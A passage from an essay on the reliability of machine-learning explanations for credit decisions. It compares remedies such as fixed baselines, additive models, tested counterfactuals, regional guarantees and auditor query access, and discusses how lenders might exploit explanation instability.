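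The random seed is a more serious problem when the lender and applicant have opposed interests. A lender could train several equally accurate models with different random seeds and deploy the one whose reasons are least likely to attract attention. Each notice would be accurate, but nobody could tell from reading it that the lender had chosen the model this way.

Caraker and colleagues also suggest that a provider may breach the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the AI Act if its model has correlated features and it doesn't disclose the instability. They acknowledge that no regulator has reviewed this interpretation. Correlation alone is too broad a test, since correlated features in the Lending Club data kept a stable order.

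### Comparing remedies

Each of the following remedies removes a different premise from the arguments above.

| Remedy | Premise it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the question and baseline in the rule | The lender can choose among valid explanations | One comparison won't suit every purpose |
| Require additive or shallow models | Features can interact freely, or the model can have any shape | Predictions may be less accurate |
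| Test counterfactuals on the model | Applicants must infer the effect of a change from attributions | Someone must choose among many counterfactuals, and retraining can invalidate them |
| Guarantee the result for a whole region | The explanation covers only one input | Proof is difficult for complex models |
| Let an auditor query the model | The examiner depends on the lender's explanation | It requires access and expertise, and gives applicants no explanation |

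Naming the question and baseline would prevent the postcode tactic. Barocas and colleagues propose that the law should at least make lenders disclose how they generate explanations. This weaker rule would let experts spot an odd comparison group but wouldn't stop a lender from using one. Fixing the baseline doesn't help applicants predict the effect of a change, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues holds even when everyone knows the baseline.

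Restricting the model removes much of the disagreement between methods. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) note that finding the reasons for a decision is straightforward for an additive model but not for a linear model with interactions. For models in which only a few features interact at a time, they recommend Shapley values with a single baseline, which require only evaluations of the model.

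If no interaction involves more than two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of how much it adds to the baseline on its own and how much the full prediction drops without it. For the refused applicant, late payments add 1 on their own and removing them lowers the full prediction by 5, so their Shapley value is 3. A model with 24 features then needs only 50 evaluations per applicant instead of millions.

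The lender still has to choose a baseline, and additivity doesn't make a single list of attributions informative. SHAP is informative for a single tree of limited depth, but popular credit models add up hundreds of trees. Enough shallow trees can produce one-feature curves as jagged as a deep tree's, and SHAP is then uninformative again. A lender whose score only rises with debt, for example, could address this by disclosing that fact as well.

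A lender that gives applicants a tested counterfactual, such as approval at a debt of 1.7, does not need to infer anything from attributions. But the lender may have retrained the model by the time the applicant has paid down the debt. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has changed. This would protect applicants but bind the lender to a model it no longer trusts.

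A regional guarantee gives applicants more room for error. Because our lender's score rises with both features, the lender can check a single case, with one late payment and a debt of 1.7, and guarantee approval to anyone with no more late payments and no more debt than that. If the lender didn't know whether each feature raised or lowered the score, it would have to analyse the whole region. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that the kinds of counterfactual they study are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings such as models with only yes-or-no features.

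An auditor with query access can measure discrimination on data the auditor chooses, so the result doesn't depend on which explanation the lender chooses. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know which legally relevant properties an auditor can assess through queries alone. The auditor also has to be sure that the model being queried is the one used to make the decisions.

Giving applicants the same access would help them explore their options, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it could reveal the model. An applicant could reconstruct a two-feature linear scorecard from three well-chosen queries that return exact scores. Lenders that want to protect trade secrets or prevent gaming are therefore unlikely to offer this access.

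Barocas and colleagues also suggest a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. This would address the conflict of interest directly, though a court would have to decide what the applicant's best interests were. The duty wouldn't make an uninformative attribution informative, because the theorems of Günther and colleagues apply even when the person giving the explanation is trying to help.
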